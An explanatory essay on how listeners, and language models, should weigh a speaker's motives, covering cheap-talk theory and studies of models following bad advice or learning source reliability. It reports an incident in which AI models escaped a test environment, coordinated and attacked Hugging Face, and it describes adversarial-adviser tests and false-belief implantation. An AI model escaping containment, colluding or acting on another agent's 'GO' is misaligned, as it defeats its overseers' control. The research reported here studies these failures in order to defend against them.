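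Weak evidence can backfire even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) finds that this can happen to a perfectly rational observer when the only distortion is publication bias, the tendency for some results to go unreported. A reader of medical journals may therefore need to consider which results are missing, whatever the researchers' motives were.

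Silence is less informative when the speaker may have had nothing to add. According to research that Barnett and colleagues mention, faint praise like that in Grice's reference letter counts against a candidate only if the referee would be expected to know of any greater strengths. Listeners may also be unsure about the speaker's agenda, in which case a seller who wants to look neutral may hold back the strongest argument. A listener who then concludes that the seller had no stronger argument will be wrong.

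### Learning from a series of half-truths

The reader can learn much more if the seller has to keep reporting. Suppose the seller runs three new trials every year and publishes one success in any year that has one. The pill doesn't work, so the seller has a success to publish in about eight years out of ten.

Suppose that in ten years there are eight with a reported success and two silent ones. A trusting reader, who treats each success as an honest report of a single trial and ignores the silent years, would be 99.6% sure that the pill works. A vigilant reader notices that a silent year is 27 times as likely if the pill doesn't work, so she ends up only about 1% sure that it does.

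A vigilant reader takes longer to recognize a good product. If the seller published a success in each of ten years, the vigilant reader would be only 91% sure that the pill works. A reader who knew that the seller ran only one trial a year would be 94% sure after four years of successes.

*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off in simulations of speakers who tell only selected truths. Trusting listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners took longer but got closer to the truth, even when the speaker cared only about persuasion. They did so by considering what else the speaker could have said, which requires knowing the options. In the pill example, the reader has to know that the seller ran three trials a year.

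People don't always work out the truth from a motivated statement. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by informants with different intentions. They report limits in how well participants reasoned about random and deliberately misleading evidence.

### When the speaker can simply lie

Milgrom's seller can hide results but can't invent them. In what economists call "cheap talk", by contrast, the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such talk can still carry information, but only in a coarse form.

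Suppose an adviser knows the best dose of a medicine for a patient, which could be anything from 0 to 100 mg, and always wants the patient to take 12 mg more. If the patient believed exact figures, the adviser would add 12 to each one. The patient would learn to subtract 12, so the adviser would add 24, and so on until exact figures became meaningless.

An adviser who wants a patient to take more than the best dose can still be honest if the message is vague. Suppose the best dose is between 0 and 100 mg, and the adviser calls it "low" if it's below 26 mg and "high" if it's above. The patient learns only which range the dose is in, so she takes the midpoint of that range, 13 mg or 63 mg. If the best dose is exactly 26 mg, the adviser would like her to take 38 mg, which is 25 mg from either midpoint, so the adviser has no preference between the messages. The adviser prefers "low" when the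 best dose is below 26 mg and "high" when it's above, and so has no reason to lie.

The number of useful messages falls as the adviser's interests move away from the patient's:

| How much more the adviser wants the patient to take | Most messages that can stay credible |
|---|---|
| 1 mg | 7 |
| 4 mg | 4 |
| 8 mg | 3 |
| 12 mg | 2 |
| 25 mg or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

An adviser whose interests are identical to the listener's can reveal everything. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the adviser's talk is no more informative than babble when their interests are exactly opposed. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof of Crawford and Sobel's theorem but confirmed the theorem itself.

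These limits apply to every listener, however clever. If the adviser says "high" for every dose above 26 mg, the word is equally likely for 40 mg and 90 mg, so a listener can't tell those doses apart by inferring the adviser's motives. A language model that reads the advice would also need information from another source to distinguish them.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. A supplement seller who could be fined for citing a false statistic, but not for choosing a flattering one, is somewhere in between.

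*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses Crawford and Sobel's results, including the figures in the table up to 12, as a benchmark for the honesty of language models that give advice. Such a model usually has the relevant facts before it answers, and it can't commit in advance to a reporting rule that an outsider could verify, so it is in a similar position to the adviser with the medicine.

### Language models as speakers

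A vigilant listener infers the truth from what a speaker says and what she knows of the speaker's motives. A researcher who already knows the truth can reverse this calculation to infer the motives.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, did this with an RSA model of polite speech. In one of their scenarios, someone who has baked a cake asks how it tasted. The language model learns how many stars out of five the speaker would give it, then picks what the speaker would say from eight options, four descriptions and their negations. The RSA model scores each option as

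$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three terms reward informing the listener, making her feel good, and giving a certain impression of the speaker. A further number, $\phi$, describes how the speaker wants to seem, from purely kind at 0 to purely informative at 1. Murthy and colleagues looked for the weights that best explained each language model's choices.

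People who want to be both honest and kind tend to say that a one-star cake was "not amazing". The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models favoured being informative by default. Versions that reasoned before answering did so more strongly, with $\phi$ about 0.2 higher than in versions that didn't. When told to be informative or to make the listener feel good, the models shifted much more than people given the same goals.

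When told to make someone feel good, the models made choices that fitted a speaker who wanted to seem kind but gave little weight to informing the listener or to how she would actually feel. Murthy and colleagues had predicted that sycophancy would produce this pattern. They haven't yet tested this prediction on models deliberately trained to flatter.

They also followed small open models, Qwen and Llama, through post-training, and found that the weights changed most in the first quarter. Feedback that stressed truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on information than feedback that stressed harmlessness. But the differences between Qwen and Llama persisted, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the training method. If that holds for larger models, post-training may adjust a model's initial habits as a speaker without replacing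 them.

On answers not used in the fitting, the fitted weights had about half the squared error of random weights. But they describe what a model says and don't show that it has such goals inside. They also come from a multiple-choice task with a short list of human motives, using models that are now well over a year old. Murthy and colleagues ran into technical problems when they tried to let models write their own replies, so nobody can yet use this method to infer the motives behind an ordinary chatbot conversation.

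### Is judging motives a fallacy?

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is a fallacy called ad hominem. How much the seller earns doesn't affect whether the seller's argument is sound. A critic could say that training a model to look for motives would teach it to commit this fallacy.

The formulas agree with the critic about arguments that the reader can check. In all of them, the motive affects only one quantity, the probability that the speaker would say this if the claim were true or false. It has no effect on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose the seller publishes all three trials, with one success and two failures, and the reader can verify the results. The chance of getting those results depends on whether the pill works and not on who publishes them. For evidence $e$, hypothesis $h$ and motive $m$,

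$$P(e \mid h, m) = P(e \mid h)$$

The reader should then be at 18% whether the page comes from the seller, a rival or a university.

If the seller shows only one success, though, the reader is relying on the seller's choice of what to show. The reader also relies on the seller for any premise the reader can't check. The argument "This pill raises a certain brain chemical, and anything that raises it improves memory, so this pill improves memory" is valid, but a reader who knows no chemistry has only the seller's word for both premises. How far to trust that word depends on why the seller gave it, so considering the motive here is not a fallacy.

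It is a mistake to conclude that a claim is false because the speaker profits from it. In the main example, the seller's recommendation still raised the buyer's belief from 50% to 53%. A favourable statement lowers belief only under further conditions, such as when the buyer has reason to expect stronger evidence or the seller earns a commission only on useless pills.

The second is to be too sure about the motive. If a patient is certain that a doctor is completely selfish ($\lambda = 0$) and gets paid the same whether the medicine is good or bad, the patient will expect the doctor to be equally likely to recommend either kind. The recommendation then doesn't change the patient's belief about the medicine, however many times the doctor repeats it. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* offers this as one explanation of political polarisation. Partisans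 can draw different conclusions from the same testimony because each side assumes that the other side's experts are selfish. Each side may be reasoning correctly from a false belief about the speaker, so better inference wouldn't make them agree.

A reader who is unsure of an adviser's motive can learn about it from how the advice turns out, though she learns little when it turns out well. Suppose she thinks the adviser is equally likely to be the friend or the seller from the main example, and she follows a recommendation to buy. If the pill works, the probability that the adviser is the seller rises only from 50% to 51%, since both usually recommend good pills. If it doesn't work, the probability rises to 84%.

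## Do current models take a speaker's motives into account?

The formulas for a vigilant listener require knowing how much the speaker cares about the listener and what the speaker stands to gain. Language models can often state both when asked, but most experiments so far suggest that they are much better at acting on this information when the prompt spells out the motive.

Wu and colleagues ran three experiments on models from 2024 and early 2025, starting with a simple game and ending with real advertisements.

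### Advice and overheard answers

Wu and colleagues tested whether models trust an overheard answer more than deliberate advice. Two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more were blue. Player 1 saw easy versions of the pictures. Player 2 saw harder versions with the same answers, made a guess, and then got a number from Player 1. Sometimes the number was Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 had "spied". Otherwise it was advice, and both players knew that advice didn't have to be honest. The same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played both parts.

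Both models moved their guesses further towards a spied answer than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared the prize than when they competed for it, and this difference was larger than in people.

Step-by-step reasoning made the models move their guesses further toward the other player's number. With it, they moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases, while people moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers. The models' first guesses were less accurate than people's, which is a good reason to move further. But this can't explain the effect of step-by-step reasoning, because the models' first guesses were about as accurate with it as without it.

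### Sixteen speakers

The next experiment used the credit card, house and medicine recommendations that psychologists had already tested on people. In the medical version, a doctor prescribes an invented drug called Zorcidac. There are 16 possible doctors, who vary in their relationship to the patient (found online, recommended, a friend or the patient's mother) and in how much the manufacturer has paid them ($0, $100, $1,000 or $10,000).

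In separate conversations, each model rated how good the drug was likely to be, how much the doctor cared about the patient and how much the payment would matter to the doctor. Wu and colleagues put the two ratings of the doctor into the formula for a vigilant listener to calculate how highly the model should have rated the drug, then compared the result with the model's actual rating. They also compared the models' judgments with people's.

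| Model | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The four large models that answer without long reasoning did best. Small models did worse, and so did o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering.

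DeepSeek-R1's average combines two very different results. The model scored 0.79 when the prompt cast it as the patient or buyer, and −0.14 when a user described the same situation and asked for its opinion, which is how people normally use a chatbot. The wording of the two versions differed little beyond the change from "your doctor friend" to "my doctor friend".

Wu and colleagues interpret the −0.14 as complete insensitivity to who was speaking and why. That seems too strong, because R1's judgments in that role still correlated at 0.45 with people's. When the formula used R1's own ratings of the speakers, its predictions correlated at only 0.16 with people's judgments, so part of the problem may be that R1 rated the speakers strangely. Wu and colleagues also ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 for most other models.

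The high scores are also limited as evidence, because a correlation shows whether a model's judgments rise and fall with the formula's, but not whether they do so by the same amount. A model that took 2 points off for a $10,000 payment could score as well as one that took off 40.

### Real advertisements

The prompts about Zorcidac state the payment in dollars, which advertisements rarely do, so Wu and colleagues used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos. They had GPT-4o remove the brand names to keep models from relying on prior associations with the product. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated the product, the trustworthiness of the channel and the value of the deal to the channel. Each model did this with and without step-by-step reasoning, and as both the viewer and the viewer's assistant.

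The correlation with the formula was below 0.2 in all 12 combinations and below 0.05 in half of them. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives in recommending the product. The correlation rose in every combination, and significantly in eight. The highest correlation was 0.31, for GPT-4o as the viewer's assistant, up from −0.01.

The effect of the reminder depended on its wording. On GPT-4o, asking about the speaker's likely goals helped in two of the four combinations and hurt in the other two, while asking whether the recommendation might be biased helped in three. Even with the best reminder, models usually fitted the formula better on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest. When GPT-4o answered directly as a viewer, its fit was 0.39 on the shortest quarter and 0.00 on the longest.

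These low correlations probably overstate the failure. All the speakers were sponsored YouTubers, who differ from one another much less than the patient's mother differs from a stranger who got $10,000 from the manufacturer. A narrow range like this lowers correlations. The segments also contain details, such as a price or a free trial, that a sensible viewer would consider but the formula ignores. Wu and colleagues had no human ratings of the same advertisements to show what a good score would be. Still, one sentence raised the scores, so the models seem to have already had some information about sponsors' motives that they weren't using.

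### Bad advice on practical tasks

A model that shops or writes code for a user can do damage by trusting the wrong source. In July 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) recounts that the models had coordinated through an improvised message board. One model had reasoned that it shouldn't attack Hugging Face, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took the message as authorisation and ran the code.

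Robinson and colleagues tested how easily six newer models follow advice of this kind: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The models worked on three kinds of task, all built from real material or real exploits:

- Web navigation: find a safe download of a video game among sites that include scams and viruses (4 tasks).
- Online shopping: choose the best of four second-hand listings, one of them a scam (10 tasks).
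- Code merging: choose the one change out of four that safely fixes a security hole (10 tasks).

Another model, GPT-5, acted as an adviser and had the right answer. The researchers told it to help in some runs, and in others to steer the working model away from the best choice or towards the worst one. They told the working model only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

| Task | No advice | Bad advice | Good advice |
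|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code merging | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average success | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Bad advice cut success by 40.6 percentage points on average. In online shopping, models that received it did slightly worse than they would have by picking a listing at random. In one task, the bad adviser recommended a classic car priced at about half as much as the others, and praised the seller's long ownership and openness. The good adviser said the same car's price was low enough to call for extra caution.

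Across models and tasks, success without advice hardly predicted success under bad advice. Bad advice cut Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 75% to zero in web navigation, but only from 70% to 60% in code merging. There were only four web tasks, however, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points.

Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the action that the adviser wanted, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The ratings averaged −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good advice. So the models usually identified the bad advice as harmful, yet they often followed it.

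*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar gap with false statistics. The researchers showed models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers who stay with a company. One source gave a margin of error that was 50 to 60 times too narrow for the sample size. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this flaw every time when given the claim alone and asked for a statistical review. In the chat, it relied on the source almost exactly as much as when the margin was valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the margin was suspicious, but still decided to give the source significant weight.

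Robinson and colleagues suggest that models follow advice they can identify as bad because training on human ratings may have made them trusting. This training rewards models for satisfying requests, and Robinson and colleagues connect the effect to sycophancy. They didn't test base models, so this explanation is a guess.

*Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky, 2026) offers a different explanation for why models leave harmful beliefs unchallenged. Accommodation means going along with what a speaker takes for granted. Suppose a user writes, "Now that the supplement has fixed my memory, how do I stop my prescription?" The user is taking for granted that the supplement worked. A cooperative listener answers the question asked, and a model that replies with a schedule for stopping has accepted the claim without assessing it. On this account, a model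 with no tendency to please users can still fail to challenge a belief, because it follows the normal rules of conversation without enough vigilance.

### Making a model act on its own ratings

Robinson and colleagues built a program that makes a model's choice depend on its rating of the advice. They call it a vigilance harness. At each step it sends the model three separate queries:

- It shows the model the advice and asks which action the adviser wants.
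- It asks the model to rate the situation that this action would lead to, from −1 to 1, without showing the advice.
- It asks the model what it would do by itself, again without showing the advice.

The adviser's arguments therefore can't influence the rating or the model's own choice. The harness uses the rating, $v$, to update $\lambda$, its running estimate of how useful the adviser is, from 0 to 1. It begins by turning the rating into two likelihoods:

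$$\ell_{\text{benevolent}} = \frac{1+v}{2}, \qquad \ell_{\text{malicious}} = 1 - \ell_{\text{benevolent}}$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the adviser is benevolent:

$$P(\text{benevolent} \mid v) = \frac{\ell_{\text{benevolent}}\,\lambda}{\ell_{\text{benevolent}}\,\lambda + \ell_{\text{malicious}}\,(1-\lambda)}$$

The harness moves only part of the way to this figure, and moves less when the rating is close to zero:

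$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,\big(P(\text{benevolent} \mid v) - \lambda\big)$$

Robinson and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Finally, the harness gives the model's own choice a weight of $\tau$, an estimate of how often the model succeeds without help, and gives the advised action a weight of $\lambda_{\text{new}}$. If the two actions differ, the harness picks the one with the larger weight.

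Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and the model succeeds 70% of the time by itself:

| Model's rating of the advised action | Probability that the adviser is benevolent | New λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.44 | The model's own |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.56 | The model's own |
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.73 | The adviser's |

After one suggestion, the adviser's choice prevails only if the model rates it at about 0.9 or higher. In web navigation, the adviser speaks at every step, so $\lambda$ can move further.

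The harness raised success under bad advice by 36.4 points, from 31% to 67%. For comparison, Robinson and colleagues simply warned the model that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and told it to follow only recommendations it believed were right. This warning raised success by 18.1 points, but made almost no difference in code merging.

Both methods made models worse at using good advice. With a good adviser, the harness lowered success by 17.2 points and the warning lowered it by 15.6. The harness also uses more computation, but it records ratings that let a user see why the model followed or ignored a suggestion.

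The harness works only as well as the ratings do. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, models were worse at recognising harmful moves, and the warning worked better than the harness.

The harness also differs from the vigilant listener in the earlier formulas because it estimates an adviser's benevolence only from how good the advice looks and ignores what the adviser stands to gain. An honest adviser who makes a mistake therefore loses as much trust as a swindler.

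### The motives that models see

Wu and colleagues told models who was speaking and what the speaker earned. Readers often don't have this information and must infer a likely motive. Models seem to infer kinder motives than people do.

*MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) is an early test with 600 multiple-choice questions about why people in everyday situations act as they do, or what they will do next. GPT-4o, the best of 29 models, matched the human consensus 81% of the time. The models' answers tended to portray people as more rational and idealistic than the human answers did.

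In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared how five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two groups of 125 and 742 people rated the character and motives of a physician in a story. The physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper.

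Models and people largely agreed about when the physician had behaved well. They disagreed about why. On a six-point scale, the models' ratings differed from people's on average by:

| Motive | Models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Wanting to help others | +1.13 |
| Duty | +0.70 |
| Self-interest | −0.91 |
| Wanting to harm or embarrass the colleague | −1.07 |

People didn't think a physician who reported the fraud wanted to help others any more than one who kept quiet, but every model did. People also suspected more hostility when the physician reported the fraud, while the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently.

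A model might notice possible malice and keep quiet about it, perhaps because post-training discourages unkind remarks. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this on Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. They trained a probe for each motive on short texts that state why someone acted, and then applied the probes at the point where Gemma was about to give its rating. They put both measures on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite one. For a physician who went to the authorities, the results were:

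| Motive | Probe's reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings attributed far more virtue to speakers than the probes detected inside the model. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the ratings and the probes didn't differ significantly. The model apparently attributed hardly any malice to speakers internally, so its ratings weren't concealing it. The probes found no more sign of malice in the base version of Gemma, which is evidence against post-training having removed it, though the base model's ratings covered too narrow a range for a full comparison.

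Gemma often attributed behaviour to malice when the story gave a reason for it. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people who explained the employee's behaviour in their own words mentioned a hostile motive in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, depending on what the employee did. Gemma mentioned one in at most 1%. After Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less.

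The internal readings come from one model of modest size, but the favorable ratings also appear in four recent Claude models, up to Fable 5.1. They rated a physician who reported the fraud higher on helpfulness and lower on selfishness and hostility than people did.

The models understate selfish motives only relative to people's judgments. The physician is fictional and has no true motive, so the people could be too cynical and the models about right. But the results suggest a weakness in how models read product pages. A page seldom mentions the seller's commission, so a model that considers a selfish motive only after someone points it out will often miss the motive.

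Models also seem to have trouble learning motives from behaviour. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the moves of players driven by motives such as greed or dislike of risk. The models were nearly as accurate as people overall, but unlike people, they didn't improve over repeated rounds, and they couldn't use what they had seen of a player to predict the same player in a different game. A reader who watches a seller publish one success a year needs to learn about the seller's motives from that pattern.

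Teachers, unlike sellers, leave things out in order to help. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a formula in which a learner averages over a language tutor's possible aims, from a quick correct answer to lasting understanding. They report that prompts based on this formula made models much better at judging tutors. However, their comparison figures for ten other models are identical, to three decimal places, to those Wu and colleagues had published for credit cards, houses and medicines. Separate experiments on a different task are very unlikely to produce the same figures, so the reported improvement is not reliable evidence.

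### Credulity and misplaced suspicion

A listener can go wrong by believing a bad source or by doubting a good one. Studies that measure only how often a model accepts false claims can't distinguish a model that judges sources well from one that also rejects true claims.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. They challenge a model on questions it consistently gets right and on questions it consistently gets wrong. Let $H$ be the share of challenges it accepts when the user is right, and $F$ the share it accepts when the user is wrong. Then

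$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The number $d'$ measures how much more readily the model accepts a valid correction than a false one. The number $c$ measures its general reluctance to give in. Two invented models show the difference:

| | Accepts when the user is right | Accepts when the user is wrong | d′ | c |
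|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushover | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Stubborn | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The stubborn model gives in to false claims one-seventh as often, but it is no better at telling them from true ones.

Basta and colleagues tested seven models and found that only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well between users who were right and users who were wrong. When the user cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five models became more willing to give in and four became worse at discriminating. Telling models to change an answer only on evidence they could check mainly changed how willing they were to concede, and improved discrimination in only one. However, models are probably less sure about the questions they get wrong, so they might yield more readily on those without recognising that the user is right. Basta and colleagues accept that $d'$, their measure of discrimination,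 doesn't prove such recognition.

Models did better when they could rely on a definite check. When acting as customer-support agents, they were allowed to change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers under pressure.

Pradhan and Goley also tried to make models more careful about statistics. On their scale, 0 means that a model's estimate follows the other sources and 1 means that it follows the source being tested. A prompt that named the exact checks to make cut Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible figures from 0.67 to 0.28, but also cut its reliance on valid figures from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call the overall pattern blanket scepticism. That is a little harsh for Opus, which had hardly distinguished between the two kinds of figures before and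 now did. However, whoever wrote the prompt had to know in advance what was wrong with the figures.

In Robinson and colleagues' harness, $\tau$ works like a dial between the two errors. In shopping and code merging the adviser speaks once, so the formula keeps $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 0.75. With $\tau$ at 0.2, the model always follows the advice. At 0.8 it never does. At 0.5 it follows any advice that it rates above zero. These are the average success rates for the two kinds of task, in which the models scored 67% without an adviser:

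| | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 31% | 95% |
| Warning prompt | 46% | 82% |
| Harness, τ = 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 57% | 97% |
| Harness, τ = model's own success rate | 65% | 78% |
| Harness, τ = 0.8 | 67% | 69% |

The model scores higher in both columns with $\tau$ at 0.5 than with no harness, so it is better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Raising $\tau$ further, to the model's own success rate, gains 8 points under bad advice but loses 19 under good advice, which mostly trades one error for the other. The table covers only 20 tasks, so small differences mean little.

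In web navigation, the same setting of 0.5 worked badly. The sites all looked dangerous, and the models rated even the right next step only 0.05 on average. They succeeded 33% of the time with good advice, compared with 79% with no adviser.

Robinson and colleagues used the model's own success rate for their main results. Over all three kinds of task, this gave 67% under bad advice and 74% under good advice, compared with 71% for models without an adviser. The harness mostly brought models back to the success rate they would have had by ignoring the advice. By these averages, it beats ignoring advice only when more than about 61% of advisers are honest, and above about 68%, a model with no harness does better still. But success rates don't measure how much harm each failure does, and a virus does more harm than a missed bargain, which is a reason to lean towards suspicion.

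The harness helps least with claims that the model can't assess for itself. If a model can't tell whether a memory pill works, its rating will be close to zero and $\lambda$ will hardly change, whether the recommendation comes from the patient's mother or from a seller on commission. The speaker's motive is then the best evidence available, but the harness doesn't use it.

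## What changes when training data carries its source, its purpose or the thinking behind it?

During training, a model usually gets only the words on the seller's page. Developers could add a note saying where the page came from, why someone wrote it or what the writer was thinking, and still train the model to predict text. Such notes change what models learn, but not always as expected. A model can work out from random labels which of two sources is more reliable, but it can also come to believe a document that opens with a warning that the document is false.

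### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on definitions from two sources without stating which source was reliable. They took questions about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so a training text might ask what "xyz" did and give the answer "queen". Separate texts defined the aliases, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random six-character strings, to mark its source. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did.

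They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on these texts, then trained it on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags but no questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about a new alias better if the definition had the reliable tag. The gap was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions. The model predicted both kinds of definition equally well. Nothing in the later training rewarded it for treating the tags differently, so it had picked up the habit of learning more from the reliable source in the first round of training.

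Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the better tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence. It was more likely to accept a wrong definition with the better tag than a right one with the worse tag, although it had seen questions and answers that showed which definition was right. A model with this habit would be more likely to believe a bad supplement trial if a respected journal had published it.

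The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, which suggests it could matter more in today's models. Nobody has fully explained it. For example, on direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", the model did better with definitions that had a brand-new tag than with those that had the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why.

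Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a similar test with two invented news outlets. TechNews and BusinessNews gave conflicting descriptions of what each of 60 fictional chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no outlet attached, which agreed with one outlet or the other. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on this text and asked it about the other 20 chatbots, which only the two outlets had described.

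| How often TechNews was right | How often the model followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

A reader who always trusts the more reliable source would follow TechNews every time in the first three rows, and the model came close to that. In the last row the outlets were equally reliable, so 60% is roughly chance. This test only required the model to recall a description, but when Berglund and colleagues asked models to act on what the more reliable source had reported, the early results were inconclusive.

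In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if the rest of the training text agreed with it. That works when most of the text is right. If sellers wrote 90 of every 100 texts about the memory pill, agreement would favour the sellers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could reinforce one another and lead a model to treat the wrong sources as reliable.

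A tag also gives each source one level of trust for everything it publishes. Joan knows about Japanese prints but deserves less trust when she is selling one, and the model can't tell from her name alone whether she is.

### Web addresses as labels

Real training documents already come with a rough source label, their web address, but developers usually discard it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document, and the models learned more from the same amount of text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared addresses with two other labels, a score for educational quality and a description of the topic and format, and found that only addresses sped up training. A model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses matched the test results of one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. According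 to *Beyond URLs* (2025), the full address works better than either the site name or the rest of the address alone.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* replaced every web address with a random string and found that its models did just as well. It concluded that the labels help by showing which documents belong together. The models could still have learned which sites to believe, since the tags in Krasheninnikov's experiment were also random strings, but better general test scores are not evidence that they did.

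A model would also learn the most from labels of this kind when the site is large. In the same training data, the top 0.2% of addresses, with more than about 1,000 documents each, supplied 41.6% of the text. A model can learn a good deal about a site from a thousand documents, but less from the dozen pages that the seller's shop probably has. Text also often spreads to sites with no visible connection to whoever wrote it, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state media.

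Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, point out that labels improve some tests but don't consistently improve next-token prediction. They trained models on artificial languages in which they knew exactly what the label revealed. Training with labels helped when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer the same information without the label. One plausible reason is that a model that always gets the label in training has less need to learn to infer the source from a few words, as it must when a user types a short question.

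A "seller" label makes the model give the seller's false claim a higher probability of appearing next, just as a correct guess about the author does. Labels help after training, if the developer has the model continue a page labeled as the work of an informed reviewer. In the earlier example, that reviewer concludes that the pill works only 5% of the time.

### Documents that carry a warning

When a developer knows that a training document is false, the obvious precaution of saying so at the top works surprisingly badly.

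In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to implant false beliefs in models. For each false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, they generated 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model came to use most of the claims like real knowledge, applying them in practical tasks and defending them in arguments.

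Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with a notice at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both notices weakened the model's belief in claims that were absurd to begin with, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible claims. Yet when the researchers showed the model such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily spotted the notice and recognised that the document was false.

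This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect models by labelling data, because the notice gave both the source of the text and the motive behind it. The model could interpret the notice when the document was in a prompt, but the notice had little effect on what the model learned from training on the document.

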